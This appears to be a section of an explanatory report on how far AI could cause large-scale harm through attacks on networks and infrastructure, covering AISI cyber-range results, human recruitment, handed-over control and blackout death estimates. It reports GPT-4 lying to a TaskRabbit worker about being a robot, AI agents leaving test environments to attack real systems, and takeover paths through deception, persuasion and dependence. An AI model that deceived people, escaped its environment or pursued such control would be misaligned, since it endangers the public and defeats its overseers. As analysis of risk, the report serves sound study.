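| Cooling Tower | An attack on industrial controls, in 7 steps | None | 3 of 10 | – |
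| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security | – | – | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* report the April and May results, which are for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. In April the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

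OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the December result. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy contained no planted route for the models to find.

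Twelve successes in a row are impressive, but a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do that about once in 20 tries (0.78¹²). The low cost is more striking. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, attacking 1,000 networks would cost $168,000. If only 1 percent of the attacks worked, the attacker would get into ten networks for $16,800 each.

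Real organisations have several defences that the test left out. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, human or AI. It was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards and, for technical reasons, one important Windows protection. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or escape a capable security team.

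Other differences make the test harder than a real attack. The NCSC thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and AISI said that larger budgets or a human partner could improve the results. AISI therefore considers its findings conservative. The findings are strong evidence that current models can break into some real, unmonitored company networks, but much weaker evidence that they can break into a power station's defended network.

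In Zero Energy, the models had to obtain an administrator's credentials, which would not by themselves stop a turbine. Cooling Tower is more relevant to physical harm, but in May AISI's ranges still had no active defenders, so nobody in the simulation could notice an attack and switch to manual control.

The security company Frenos tested how well AI models could plan attacks on water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, three leading commercial models produced workable plans about 90 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have, and Frenos did not show that any model could find and attack a target on its own.

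Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In 2025, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking, and it later measured smaller gaps. If the gap stays this small, the safeguards on commercial models will give defenders only months to prepare.

On several occasions in 2026, AI agents left their test environments and attacked real systems, including those of Australia's health ministry and American government agencies, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

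### People who act for an AI

A person who uses AI to plan an attack can do the physical work themselves, but an AI system acting on its own would have to get someone else to do it. It could deceive, pay or persuade them.

Deception is already routine in computer crime. Adevărul lists phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, among hackers' main methods. An attacker needs to fool only one person. If each of 500 employees has an independent 1 percent chance of falling for a message, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. Dubber and Lazar point out that language models can easily write such messages. But tricking an employee usually gives the attacker access to a computer, which is very different from getting someone to spend weeks building or repairing something.

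OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes an early example of an AI recruiting someone. During a safety test, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep automated programs out. A researcher operated the website for the model, which could not yet do so itself. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. The case shows that a worker may help with a small, harmless-looking task without knowing who is asking, but not that people would do something dangerous for an AI.

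Paying a skilled worker avoids the problem of inexperience, which AI advice hasn't solved. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with AI did not clearly do better than novices without it. But experienced people are more likely to recognise a dangerous request, and many jobs involve licences, inspections or colleagues.

Each person hired makes an attack harder to keep secret, as in the earlier example of a drone attack. Hiring people is therefore a poor way to prepare a large attack in secret, unless most of them sympathise with its purpose.

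People hired for work that looks like ordinary business may see nothing suspicious to report. A company that took its orders from an AI could openly hire thousands of people to build data centres or robot factories. Workers might even know that an AI was in charge and see no reason to object. This makes paid labour more useful to an AI for gaining power over several years than for killing many people in a day.

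Persuasion could make workers less likely to defect, because people who believe in a cause may accept danger and keep its secrets. An AI could also talk to thousands of people at once and concentrate on the few who responded. However, it is much harder to persuade someone to kill than to change an opinion or donate money. In the terrorist plots in which AI has served as an "operational assistant", people used it to help with their own attacks.

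### Control that people hand over

An AI might gain control of infrastructure without tricking or bribing anyone. In *Takeover Not Required*, Duncan Sabien argues that people will willingly hand over control because AI does the work better. The essay is his personal view, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of AI far more capable than people.

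Sabien's argument starts with competition. If two investment firms have equally good trading software, and one has staff check every recommendation while the other follows the software blindly, the second can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. It earns far more if the software really does trade better than people. Sabien expects the same pressure to drop human checks wherever AI performs well. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most useful one available, so people would already have connected it to much of the economy.

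He then argues that they could not disconnect it in time. Suppose a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. Once doctors rely on the system, removing it means letting 100 people a week die. Experts would disagree about whether the danger was real, and everyone who would lose money or services would have a reason to resist. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute, but critics objected to the cost and danger, and the country held a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights instead.

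The comparison with Edison is weak because few people would risk lives for a tribute, but many might do so to stop an attack. Organisations do switch off important systems when they see an immediate threat. In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took a range of services offline during a cyberattack but kept paying pensions and benefits, according to *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). However, the department acted alone, the attack was already under way, and its most important service could keep running. Sabien is concerned with a disputed threat and a shutdown that many countries would have to agree on.

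His trading example also doesn't apply well to power and water. A trader learns within days whether a strategy makes money, and one bad trade rarely kills anyone. A grid operator faces safety regulation and may lose more from one disaster than it gains from years of slightly better efficiency. An operator can also let AI recommend changes without giving it control of the switches. But a utility that trusts its software may gradually stop training people to work without it. Cutting a plant's staff from six to two saves money while the software works, and when it fails, the four who left may have forgotten how to run the plant.

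### How far the harm could go

Deaths in past blackouts help show what a large attack on a grid might do. According to MIRI's essay, the 2003 blackout in New York and other areas affected about 50 million people, lasted 29 hours and led to as many as 90 deaths. If 1 percent of people die in a normal year, about 1,655 of those people would have died in that time anyway. 90 more deaths would be an increase of about 5 percent, half the invented figure in the earlier blackout example.

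Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?* cites a scenario from GovAI, a research organisation, in which a cyberattack cuts off power to 100 million Americans for a week and costs $100 billion. If deaths rose by the same 5 percent, about 1,000 extra people would die. That is ten times the 100-death threshold for large-scale harm, but one-thousandth of a million deaths. GovAI considers smaller attacks more likely.

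The estimate could be much too low for a long blackout or one in bad weather. Sabien puts deaths from the 2021 Texas power failure, which happened during a severe winter storm, at about 700. After several weeks without power, shortages of clean water, fuel and medicine could raise the death rate many times over, so the rate in a 29-hour blackout is a poor basis for estimating deaths in a much longer one.

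An attacker on a computer network could therefore cause hundreds or thousands of deaths without robots, hired workers or lasting control of the places affected. Software might kill millions by producing a false warning that started a nuclear war, since armies already have the weapons. Killing millions through blackouts would probably require keeping power and water off for months while crews tried to restore them. An attacker could delay the crews by disrupting their phones, maps and records, but the crews could still drive to a substation and replace damaged parts. Stopping them permanently would require people or machines at the site.

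To rule for long, an AI would need less violence but more cooperation from people. If people had handed over their infrastructure willingly, they might keep repairing it for years because they needed the electricity too. But the AI would still depend on them until robots could do their work.
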